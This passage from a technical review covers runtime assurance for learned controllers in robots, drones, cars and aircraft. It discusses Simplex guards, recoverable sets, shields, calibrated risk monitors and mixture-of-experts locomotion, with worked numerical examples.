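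Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, work this out for a small simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking. A rover moving at speed v with braking a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. This rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its braking is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres. The guard adds a clearance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. A state at full speed is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. At half speed, 0.26 metres is enough.

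Miller and colleagues show with a three-state example that checking only the next moment or two can fail to keep the machine safe. The untrusted controller moves the machine from the first state to a second, which is safe, but every action available there leads to a third, which is not. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because a chain of safe states that leads unavoidably to an unsafe one can be longer than any fixed horizon. The same thing could happen to the bridge-inspection drone. Suppose it can brake at 4 metres per second squared and is 1.9 metres from a pier, closing at 4 metres per second. A check of the next twentieth of a second finds no collision, but the drone needs two metres to stop and will hit the pier even if it brakes at once.

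Miller and colleagues also tested guards on a simulated car following another. A guard that looked ahead by simulation let the car get too close from two of the three starting conditions, and a guard that computed all reachable states let it get too close from one of the three. They attribute such failures to the flaw in looking ahead, but also report that the guards in this scenario used a recoverable set. The failures occurred only after they changed the car's starting position and speed, so the car may have started outside the set, where the theorem does not apply.

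### Three guards on one drone

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) present *SOTER*, a programming language for building guards, and use it for a surveillance drone. Every Δ seconds, the monitor computes every state the drone could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands the untrusted controller issues. If any of these states is unsafe, the fallback takes over. The horizon is 2Δ because the monitor will not run again for Δ seconds, and the fallback then needs time to act. The fallback returns control once the drone is in a smaller set of states, from which no commands could cause harm within 2Δ. The only thing engineers need to know about the untrusted controller is the range of commands it can issue.

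The drone has three such guards:

- One protects against faults in the route planner, into which Desai and colleagues had deliberately inserted bugs.
- One protects against faults in the controller that flies the drone between waypoints.
- One protects the battery. At each check, the monitor subtracts the most charge that any commands could use within 2Δ. If the remainder might not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the fallback lands the drone.

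Each guard's proof assumes the worst about the rest of the software, so all three guarantees hold together as long as no two modules control the same output. Exit sets don't have to fit inside entry sets, as they do with contracts between specialists. But no guard can rely on another. Desai and colleagues leave open the case in which one module's fallback is safe only if a second module has also switched to its fallback. This could easily arise on the bridge drone, where a slow descent might be safe only once the route planner has stopped issuing new waypoints.

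In 104 hours of simulation, the drone flew about 1,505 kilometres, with the untrusted controllers active more than 96% of the time. On one test circuit, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 24 with the fallback alone and 14 with the guard. The fallbacks averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times, although Desai and colleagues had proved the design safe. In every crash, the monitor had signalled a switch to the fallback, but the computer had not run it in time. The proof assumes that the fallback runs at least once every Δ seconds, and the simulation used ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee this.

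Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes but had not yet tried one. Sha had already listed timeliness as one of three properties that engineers must verify. The other two are that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the guard, and that the simple component works correctly despite the faults it is supposed to withstand.

### Giving control back to the policy

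In the original Simplex designs, a controller that had proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues return control automatically and retrain the network in the meantime. Their rover's fallback returns control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another take-over for the next four steps. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing actions. A simulator computes where each one would have led, and training penalises those that would have left the recoverable set.

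In 10,000 runs, the rover's fallback took over in 456, which provided about 71,000 steps for retraining. Phan and colleagues tested the network from 1,000 starting positions before and after retraining, ending a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable action. Retraining reduced the number of runs that ended this way from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Even three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations where the network had failed.

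Phan and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. The fallback switches the pump off but cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the recoverable set must exclude states in which the patient has had too much. They deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

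The safety proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining. But a guard can hide faults during training. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum while a guard replaced every unrecoverable action, and the networks learned only from the replacements. These networks later proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with a penalty for such actions never did. A specialist that has always trained with a guard may therefore depend on it completely, so engineers should not count the two as independent layers of protection.

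### Checking the fallback's plan in flight

Proving a fallback safe in advance is difficult for machines with complicated motion. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by having the guard always hold a complete escape plan that it has already checked. Each step goes as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
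2. An unproved fallback planner produces a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and then tries to bring the machine to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout and ends in a situation that will remain safe forever, such as standing still, the monitor stores this plan in place of the old one.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
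5. The machine executes the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command.

The induction is now about the stored plan. If that plan is permanently safe, what remains after executing one command is also permanently safe, and the monitor only ever replaces it with another permanently safe plan. A machine that starts with a safe plan therefore stays safe even if the untrusted controller and the planner are both wrong. Because Mehmood and colleagues require every plan to be safe indefinitely, this guarantee does not depend on all the safe states forming a recoverable set. Miller and colleagues say that it does, which would be correct if the monitor checked a plan for only a few seconds.

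In one test of the method, 12 simulated robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The guard rejected the proposed plan ten times, and the robots never came closer to each other than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7. In a second test, simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, and the guard had to keep them 1,500 feet apart. The fallback planner in this test used early ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for two aircraft.

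| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the guarded aircraft flew much straighter because the guard intervened only when necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

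The controller makes a decision every two seconds, so the guard's checks have to be fast. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on one processor, or just over one second with a processor for each aircraft. In the aircraft tests, the guard checked its plans with the same model that moved the simulated aircraft, so its predictions were exact. A real aircraft will deviate from any model, so the guard would have to check a range of possible paths. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations of motion are much simpler than an aircraft's.

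### Shields and filters

Simplex guards choose between two controllers, while an action shield uses a list of permitted actions for each state. A program computes the list in advance by treating the problem as a game against the environment, and permits an action only if some policy could keep the machine safe afterwards. A shield can therefore permit more than a Simplex guard, which checks whether one particular fallback could recover. But the program has to solve the game for every state, so the method suits machines with a limited number of states and actions, or ones that engineers can approximate that way.

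A barrier-function filter constrains commands to satisfy the control-barrier condition, changing each one as little as possible. If the drone approaches a pier slightly too fast, the filter slows it down slightly, whereas a Simplex guard would take control away from the specialist. The filter gives smoother flight, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that its constraints may become impossible to satisfy at some step. The filter would then have no safe command to send, while their own guard would still have its stored plan.

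### Several proposals and one test

These proofs assume that the monitor never accepts a bad action. In practice, the monitor may rely on a statistical test with some error rate, such as a learned network that estimates whether an action is dangerous. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error rate that is acceptable when the controller proposes one action can become unacceptable when it proposes several.

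Suppose that the test wrongly accepts an unsafe action with probability α, that all k proposals are unsafe, and that errors on different proposals are independent. The test rejects all of them with probability (1 − α)ᵏ, so it lets at least one through with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With α = 0.05, this probability is 0.40 for ten proposals and 0.92 for fifty. A selector that queries five specialists in turn and uses the first action to pass would execute an unsafe one with probability 0.23, even if none of the specialists is adversarial.

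If the errors are not independent, the probability of at least one error can be as high as kα, or 0.50 for ten proposals. If the test errs on either all the proposals or none, the probability stays at 0.05. Five specialists that propose very different commands are therefore more of a problem than five that propose nearly the same one, because they give a faulty test more chances to make a mistake, even though diversity is supposed to be an advantage of having several specialists. Engineers could compensate by testing each of k proposals at level α/k, but only if they limit the number of proposals in advance.

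### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues recommend that the guard determine which actions are acceptable before it evaluates any proposals. It first computes a set C of states that contains the true state with high probability. It then accepts only actions that are safe in every state in C, where "safe" means that the machine stays within its limits and the fallback can still take over.

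Suppose the bridge drone's sensors put the pier two metres away, with a possible error of 0.3 metres. The guard has to assume the pier is only 1.7 metres away. If the drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and we ignore the delay before the next check, the guard should accept approach speeds up to about 3.7 metres per second, compared with 4 if the distance were exact. The guard can accept an unsafe action only if the pier is closer than 1.7 metres, and the probability of that does not depend on how many actions the specialists propose.

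Wan and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee is also necessary. The worst possible controller has access to the true state and picks a bad action whenever the accepted set contains one, so it executes a bad action with exactly the probability that the set contains one. Any limit on accepted bad actions that holds for every controller must therefore limit that probability. A machine may still be safe without such a limit, since an action that lacks a guarantee does not always cause harm.

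Over a whole mission, the probability of a safety violation is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside C. εₜ is the probability that the guard incorrectly computes, at step t, which actions are safe throughout C. η is the probability that the design-time argument fails, including the argument for the fallback. The bound does not depend on the specialists or the selector, and it holds even if someone replaces them mid-flight.

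Over a 20-minute flight with 20 checks per second, or 24,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million per step adds up to 2.4%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a computation with no randomness, which makes every εₜ zero, and a value of Γ that covers the whole flight at once. They also warn against building C from a separate 95% range for each quantity, because with 13 independent quantities, all the ranges are correct together only 51% of the time.

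The bound also requires that every command pass the guard before reaching the motors. A rule that skips the check when the selector is very confident would break this requirement and let an overconfident selector send any command. The guard may use a specialist's suggestions to narrow the set of commands it accepts, but not to widen it.

If these conditions hold, a manufacturer can retrain a specialist or add a new one without a new safety argument. The easiest condition to overlook is that Γ must hold for any behaviour of the specialists. If engineers measured the accuracy of the drone's position estimates on flights with the old inspection specialist, and the new one flies faster and blurs the camera images, the old value of Γ no longer applies. The theorem also covers only one guard, and Wan and colleagues note that the calculation would have to be redone for several guards on separate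 channels, as on Desai and colleagues' drone.

### What the sensors cannot tell apart

Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's state estimates are accurate within known bounds. Phan and colleagues assume that the guard has access to the full state, and acknowledge that reconstructing it from past readings is error-prone. In a controller divided by function, the estimates may come from a neural network, as they do on the taxiing aircraft and the four-legged robot. The guard then depends on a neural network, which it was supposed to avoid. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that can check the networks' behaviour as well as the machine's state, and reports tests on a pendulum and on a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. This may catch some bad estimates, but a monitor cannot recover information that the sensors did not collect.

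Wan and colleagues put a number on this limit. Suppose an action is safe in state x but unsafe in state x′, and the sensors have trouble telling the two apart. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that x and x′ give to any event the guard could observe. It is 0 if the states look identical and 1 if the sensors always distinguish them. Let ᾱ be the permitted probability of accepting an unsafe set of actions in x′, and β the probability of refusing the action in x, where it is safe. Then

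ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts from x′, where the guard accepts the action with probability at most ᾱ. In x, the acceptance probability can be at most δ higher, so 1 − β is at most ᾱ + δ.

Suppose the drone's camera can barely distinguish clear air from a thin cable, with δ = 0.1, and the guard may approve flying forward at most once in every 1,000 cases where a cable is ahead. The guard then has to refuse at least 89.9% of the time when the air is clear. Better software cannot change this. More pictures may help if each one carries some information about the cable, but not if the cable never shows up in them. Ivanov and colleagues' real racing car had a similar problem when shiny walls produced laser readings that looked like open space.

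Such machines can operate safely despite the bound. The drone's makers can exclude sites with cables from the operational domain, or fit a sensor that detects cables. The guard can also allow only actions that are safe in both cases, such as hovering, or switch to the fallback.

### How much caution costs

A guard that intervenes too often makes the specialists pointless. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that the elliptical recoverable sets of the original Simplex designs are usually very conservative. Miller and colleagues give an example in which this caution is unnecessary. The untrusted controller moves a machine out of the recoverable set and always brings it back on the next step. The machine would stay safe forever, but the guard always blocks the controller because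 the fallback could not recover from the intermediate state.

How much a guard restricts the untrusted controller varies greatly. In Miller and colleagues' tests, a guard that computed reachable states let that controller act 7% of the time in one vehicle-following task and 78% in a version with an obstacle. They also trained a neural network to choose between the two controllers, with a large penalty for unsafe states. This raised the 7% to 57% but lowered the 78% to 53%. Neither guard failed in 100 random runs of each task. Miller and colleagues prove that the best possible selector under their penalty is safe whenever a safe one exists, but training may not find it. The evidence that the trained network is safe therefore comes from tests, and 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

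Other work makes the guard less cautious while keeping the proof. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that a guard for a small electricity grid switched to the fallback controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues prove the fallback safe in advance and let the guard adapt during operation so that the untrusted controller stays active for longer.

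### Where the fallback stops working

The recoverable set can be larger if the fallback has less to do. Zhong and colleagues observe that both controllers perform the same task in the original Simplex design, whereas the fallback in later designs with larger sets only keeps the machine safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise does not require the two controllers to offer equivalent functions. For the rover, stopping is enough. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a person can intervene, which works only while the fuel lasts. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* criticises existing fallback designs for setting no deadline for recovery.

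A mechanical failure can make a fallback useless just when the machine needs it. If the bridge drone loses a rotor, it may no longer be able to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and a guard designed for that braking rate will let it fly too close to the pier. On Turrisi and colleagues' four-legged robot, a crouch that is safe on four working legs may tip the robot over on three. A guard for that robot would need a recoverable set and a fallback for each pattern of failed legs, and a reliable way to detect which legs have failed.

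## Controlled experiments with specialists, selectors and monitors

Turrisi and colleagues built a four-legged robot with a specialist for each pattern of failed legs, and also tested whether the specialists helped. Such experiments can measure how well a controller works on machines far too complicated for a verification program to check. But most measure task completion or reward, and only some count dangerous events.

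### Specialists against a single walking policy

Turrisi and colleagues compared the rewards of 8,192 simulated robots under four conditions: no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, and both hind legs failed. With no failure, the specialists and a single policy earned about the same reward. The specialists earned more with one failed leg, and their lead was largest when both hind legs failed.

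Each specialist in this comparison had layers as large as the single policy's, so the modular controller had more weights in total. But specialists with 32 units per layer did about as well as a single policy with 128, even though four such specialists have only about a quarter as many weights between their hidden layers. Size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MoE-Loco*, gave both designs the same total number of weights. Their robot walks on four legs or two without a camera, and its policy blends the outputs of six experts. A simulated run succeeded if the robot came within a metre of the finish in 400 seconds.

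| Course | Six blended experts | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed obstacles, both gaits | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Crawling under barriers | 92.4% | 26.4% |
| Stepping over bars | 88.6% | 84.8% |
| Stairs, on four legs | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Stairs down, on two legs | 96.4% | 45.3% |
| Slopes, on four legs | 95.6% | 98.8% |

Huang and colleagues also investigated why the single network struggled. They compared the directions in which two tasks, stepping over bars on four legs and climbing a slope on two, changed the weights during training. The similarity of two directions ranges from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite). It was −0.13 in the single network, so progress on one task tended to undo progress on the other, and 0.28 with experts. Jacobs and colleagues set out to reduce such interference in 1991, and it may also explain why the racing car's specialists learned to drive when single networks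 did not.

On a real robot, with 20 trials per test, the experts again had the higher success rate on every course. These results are good reasons to train specialists, but they have limited bearing on safety because getting stuck under a barrier and falling off the course count equally as failures.

Specialists also need more training data. Turrisi and colleagues trained each specialist only on simulated robots with the fault it handles, which made training noisier. They used more than 16,000 simulated robots to give each specialist about 4,000, and expect the problem to grow with the number of specialists.

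### Do the experts specialise?

When training decides how to divide the task, the usual evidence of specialisation is a chart showing when the selector uses each expert. Huang and colleagues' charts show different weights for different tasks, with a clear difference between two-legged and four-legged gaits. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) reports that one expert in a robot-arm controller was used more whenever the arm positioned itself over a target or opened its gripper. *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that related skills used similar experts, and describes this as qualitative evidence.

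Switching experts off is a better test of what each can do than charting their usage, because an expert might be active during gripper release and contribute nothing that another could not supply. Huang and colleagues kept only two of their six experts, one that seemed to handle balance and one that lifted a front leg, and doubled the weight of the leg-lifting expert. Without further training, the robot walked while repeatedly kicking a ball with a front leg. The two experts evidently had separate, recognisable functions, although this was one demonstration and the researchers chose the pair after studying all six.

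In the robot-arm controllers, the experts are parts of layers inside a larger network, so no one can run a single expert alone to test whether it releases a cup safely. The number of experts made little difference in *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation*. Four per layer worked best, but three, six and eight scored 0.957, 0.958 and 0.950. One might expect the number to matter more if the experts corresponded to distinct skills that the task required.

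Training can also fail to produce specialists at all. In expert collapse, the selector sends nearly everything to a few experts and the others learn little. *Learning Multi-Modal Trajectory Policies for Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation* (2026) counters this by adding random noise to the selector's scores during training, so that rarely chosen experts still get some training. Another remedy is to penalise uneven use. *CoRDE* (2026) objects that physical tasks are naturally uneven, so forcing equal use distorts the division of work. It also argues that experts without meaningful boundaries are prone to unpredictable switching. An inspector therefore should not take equal use as a sign of a sensible division, since some specialists, such as the landing specialist on the bridge-inspection drone, ought to be idle most of the time.

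### Failures at the hand-over

*Acrobotics* (2025), which proposes a single policy for acrobatic four-legged robots, argues that dividing a controller into predefined skills can cause sudden, jerky transitions. This is plausible, but the paper uses it to justify the design and gives no failure rate to support it. Neither Turrisi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues count failures at hand-overs separately.

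One cannot work out the rate from Huang and colleagues' success rates either. Their robot completed the mixed course more often (87.9%) than the stairs course (68.4%), although the mixed course includes stairs. The stairs course must therefore have been harder in some way, so the difference between the two success rates gives no information about transitions.

Turrisi and colleagues tested a real robot, which crossed rocks on four legs, returned over flat ground on its front legs alone, and then crossed the rocks again on three. This shows that the specialists work outside the simulator. But they do not report how often the fault detector is right or how long it takes to detect a fault, and if a leg fails in mid-stride, the wrong specialist controls the robot until the detector identifies the fault.

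Researchers could measure how much a hand-over raises the failure rate by starting a specialist many times from its own training states and equally often from the states in which its predecessor actually leaves the machine, then comparing the failure rates. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, they would need about 2,300 runs of each kind (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). That is easy in simulation but laborious with a real robot that may break when it falls.

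### A small car that blends two unproved controllers

A Simplex guard needs a fallback that engineers can trust. Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues described a model car without one in *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (2019). One of its two controllers was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other used conventional image processing to find the lane markings and steered 30 degrees left, 30 degrees right or straight ahead. It identified the type of track segment correctly in 89.6% of test images. The network was safer on the straights and the lane detector was safer in the curves, so neither could serve as a fallback everywhere.

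The researchers blended the steering angles from the network and the lane detector. In the simpler version, if the two angles differed by more than a threshold, the car slowed down and used 80% of the network's angle plus 20% of the lane detector's. For example, if the network steers 10 degrees to the right and the lane detector 30, the blend is 14 degrees. If the controllers agreed, the car followed the network and sped up. A second version used reinforcement learning to adjust the weights and the speed to the track segment.

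Over ten laps of an indoor track, the two versions crossed the track boundary 40% and 60% less often than the network alone. It is unclear how much of this came from blending, because the blended car slowed down whenever its controllers disagreed, while the comparison runs held a constant speed. Ramakrishna and colleagues later sorted the blended car's violations by speed, but this does not make the comparison fair, because a car that slows for difficult places does most of its fast driving in easy ones. Testing a car that slowed down on disagreement but followed only the network would have separated the effect of slowing from that of blending.

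The researchers had also tuned the simple version's weights by trial and error on the same track until violations stopped falling. The result shows good weights exist for that track. A fair estimate for other tracks would require testing on tracks not used for tuning.

### Choosing among fifteen driving controllers

Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, argue that averaging controllers wastes their individual strengths. Their simulated car has 15 controllers that steer from camera images. A selector picks one based on the context, which consists of the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at a junction, and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second scenario adds pedestrians and lets the controllers set the speed.

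The selector estimates the probability that controller c breaks the safety rule in context ξ as

σ(θ_c · ξ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here ξ is a list of numbers describing the context, and θ_c is a list of weights learned for controller c. The selector picks the controller with the lowest estimate, or a fallback if even that estimate is too high. To learn the weights, a program repeatedly picks the combination of context and controller whose estimate is most uncertain, runs a simulation, and records whether the car broke the rule. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, after the gambler who must find out which slot machine pays best.

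Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested each method in 500 simulations. The rule forbade leaving the lane for more than 30 simulation steps and, in the second scenario, any collision. The results depended on how the controllers had been trained:

- When each controller had learned only one kind of context and the tests stayed within those contexts, averaging broke the rule in more than half of the steering runs and almost 90% of the traffic runs. Selection improved the success rate by around 30%, even without the fallback.
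- When the tests also included contexts that no controller had learned, every method broke the rule in more than half of the runs. In the steering scenario, a network that blended the controllers with context-dependent weights did slightly better than selection without the fallback.
- When every controller had learned all the contexts, averaging was slightly better than selection at steering, again without the fallback.

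Selection helps most when the controllers have different strengths and the selector can recognise the context. In a smaller test with four controllers, the selector sometimes confused heavy rain at noon with heavy rain at sunset. This had little effect on performance because the two controllers concerned did almost equally well in both conditions.

Even in the first case, the best success rates were only about 80% for steering and 70% in traffic, and the selector reached them with a 30% rate of needless switches to the fallback. The fallback uses the simulator's own lane-following behaviour, which a real car would not have. These figures support a ranking of methods but are far below what a road vehicle needs.

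Safety scores also need to be reported with the rate of needless switches, because a selector that always chose the fallback would score very well on safety alone. In the traffic scenario, a neural network trained on randomly chosen runs eventually became safer than the simpler selector, but by then it was switching needlessly about 47% of the time, while the simpler selector made no needless switches. In the steering test, 15 broadly trained controllers were only 3% better than one, but using them reduced needless switches to the fallback.

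Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that the gap between their selector and the best selector of the same kind shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T, where T is the number of training runs. Increasing T from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces this bound by a factor of about six. The guarantee covers only the choice among controllers, so if all 15 fail in fog, even the best possible selector will fail there unless it uses the fallback.

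Selectors of this kind can also be trained for aims other than safety. *AgentMoT* (2026) describes one that chooses between a default driving planner and two alternatives that require more computation. Its training reward combines a driving score with penalties for straying from an expert's path and for delay, so a faster plan can outrank a slightly better one. The program scores each plan by replaying three seconds of recorded traffic, which lets it compare all three planners in the same situation. However, the recorded cars do not react to the planner's actions, and a mistake that causes a crash after four seconds is not penalized.

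### Monitors that estimate risk

The bridge-inspection drone's rule-based guards check whether a state is recoverable. If the sensors leave the state uncertain, a monitor can estimate the probability of harm instead. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability that the machine breaks its safety requirement within a set number of steps, given everything observed so far.

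Suppose the drone's images suggest a 20% chance that a cable lies ahead. If there is a cable, the drone has a 50% chance of hitting it within two seconds, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If engineers know only that this second probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6, a cautious monitor uses 0.6 and reports a risk of 0.12. Skurka and colleagues learn such ranges from simulated runs. They prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same sensors. The ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular cable because it has only the sensor data. Wider ranges make the monitor safer but produce more false alarms.

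Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor a learned policy together with an unproven learned barrier function. At each state the machine visits, the monitor checks the conditions that a true barrier function would satisfy. A violation can give warning well before a crash, but it may also mean that the policy is fine and the barrier function is wrong. They use the violations to repair both the policy and the barrier function through further training. Since the monitor checks only visited states, these repairs can raise the safety rate but don't prove anything about unvisited states.

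### Calibrating a monitor by its past errors

A learned monitor's estimates may be systematically too optimistic. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that measures past errors on fresh data and adds a matching safety margin, whatever model produced the estimates. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applied it to a simulated car that overtakes another while a third comes the other way. The ordinary controller drives forward without avoiding anyone. A learned fallback takes over when a learned function V predicts too small a safety margin. V estimates, roughly, the smallest margin the car will have if the fallback drives from now on. The calibration goes as follows:

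1. Run the system many times and pick one random state from each run, 10,000 in all.
2. From each state, let the fallback drive and record the margin V* that it really achieves.
3. Compute the error max(0, V − V*), which is positive only when the estimate was too optimistic.
4. Sort the errors. To allow an error rate α of 6%, take the 9,401st smallest and call it q.
5. In operation, subtract q from every estimate, and keep the ordinary controller only if the result is positive.

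Suppose a new state comes from the same source as the 10,000 calibration states. Its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 10,001 errors, so it is no larger than q with probability at least 9,401/10,001, or 94%. This holds for any network and any shape of error distribution.

However, the 94% is an average taken first over the possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. With 99 calibration states and a target of 95%, the true coverage for a particular set typically varies by about two percentage points either way. With 9,999 states, it varies by about 0.2 points.

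The coverage guarantee also averages over conditions, which matters more for safety. Suppose nine tenths of the drone's calibration flights were in calm air and one tenth in gusts. A monitor that is right in 99% of calm states and 59% of gusty ones has 95% coverage overall. If the drone then works for a week in gusts, the relevant figure is 59%. Similarly, if only 1% of the calibration states were dangerous, the monitor could be wrong in every one of them and still meet a 95% guarantee.

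Calibration can change which states the car visits, because a larger q makes the fallback take over earlier and so leads the car into states that were rare in the calibration runs. The violation rate did not fall steadily as α decreased, although Tabbara and colleagues had expected smaller values to make the car safer. They trained five versions of the guard, differing only in their random initial weights, and tested each in 50 runs with α = 0.06. The unguarded car hit another vehicle or left the road in 23 runs, and the guarded cars did so in 4, 11, 1, 2 and 3. The worst guard had the largest q, and probably used its fallback in many states for which training had not prepared it. Chance in training can evidently change results as much as many reported differences between designs, so a comparison of specialists with a single policy needs several training runs of each.

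Tabbara and colleagues then combined all five guards, and the car had 2 violations in 50 runs. They say this matches the best single guard, which had 1. There were too few runs to tell which is better, and 2 violations in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The combination would still be useful if engineers did not know in advance which guard was the bad one.

But its rule keeps the ordinary controller in charge if any of the five guards rates the next state as safe, so one guard that wrongly does so can override four correct ones. The chance of at least one such error grows with the number of guards, here from 6% for one to as much as 30% for five, as it does when a fallible test is applied to several proposals.

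To deal with the change in conditions, Tabbara and colleagues propose a second stage, in which they run the finished system from random starting states and count the runs that contain a violation. If k of N runs do, they estimate that the probability of a safe run is on average at least (N − k)/(N + 1), which is 94% for 2 in 50. This estimate covers whole runs and includes the effects of switching. But it is essentially a success count, and it applies only while starting states and traffic resemble those of the test.

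### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

A proof about a neural controller holds only under its assumptions, so these must be checked in operation. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) describe a way to do this in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. Engineers first prove the system safe under a stated combination of assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor so that an assumption given a confidence of 0.9 holds about 90% of the time. Finally, they combine the estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

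Suppose the drone's proof assumes that the wind is below ten metres per second and that the position error is below 0.3 metres, and the monitors report confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 in these assumptions. If the two are independent, the confidence that both hold is the product, 0.855. Without independence, it could be anything from 0.85 to 0.90. That range is narrow, but if both monitors report 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

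Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing out of a valley and on an underwater vehicle, both with neural controllers. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the separate ones and predicted safety violations successfully. Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the combined error, provided that breaking an assumption usually leads to failure. Many proofs do not meet this condition. The racing car's proof, for example, covers only a tiny range of headings at the start of each segment, but a car slightly outside that range will usually get round the next corner anyway. A monitor of that assumption would raise constant alarms about a car driving safely.

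A monitor can also be well calibrated but not useful. If 95% of flights are safe, a monitor that always reports 0.95 is perfectly calibrated and never warns of anything. Engineers need to know how much a monitor's reports differ between safe and unsafe flights.

### Written rules for laboratory robots

Large robot policies trained on many tasks, often called robot foundation models, usually come with no proof whose assumptions a monitor could check. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes the conditions from written laboratory rules instead. A language model translates a rule, such as one against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, into a condition that a program can check. Before the robot pours anything, the monitor looks up what the receiving container holds and blocks the action if the two substances are incompatible. Like other guards, the monitor can work with any policy,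 but it was tested with a policy smaller than a foundation model, trained by imitation.

In a simulated laboratory, improving the translator that turns safety rules into conditions for the monitors to check reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% and needless interventions from 11.3% to 6.2%. The robot had monitors in both cases, so these figures measure the benefit of better translation, not of adding monitors. But the improved translator reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of the rules. Some inexact versions may be harmless rewordings, while others will make the monitor check the wrong thing, however reliably it runs. The monitor also relies on the simulator for the contents, volume and temperature of every container. A real robot would have to infer these from labels, cameras and records, and could mistake an unlabelled beaker of bleach for water.

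### What remains after detection and fallback

Simple arithmetic shows what such success rates mean for a whole machine. Suppose the bridge-inspection drone's specialists bring it into a dangerous state once in 1,000 flight hours. The monitor detects 95% of these states, and the fallback succeeds in 99% of the cases where it takes over. The guard then prevents harm in 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% of cases, and the remaining rate is

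0.001 × (1 − 0.9405) = 0.0000595 per hour,

or about 6 in 100,000 hours, compared with 100 without the guard. About five of the six are dangers that the monitor misses, and one is a failed fallback. A perfect fallback would therefore reduce the total only to five, whereas halving the misses would reduce it to about 3.5.

The calculation assumes that detection and fallback fail independently. If strong gusts cause the dangers that the monitor detects and also make emergency landings harder, the fallback might succeed in only 90% of those cases, and the remaining rate would be 14.5 per 100,000 hours. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. At twenty checks a second, the monitor makes 72,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm per million checks would trigger 72 needless landings for every real danger. If one needless landing in 1,000 caused harm, that would add about 7 harmful events per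 100,000 hours, which is more than the original calculation leaves from real dangers.

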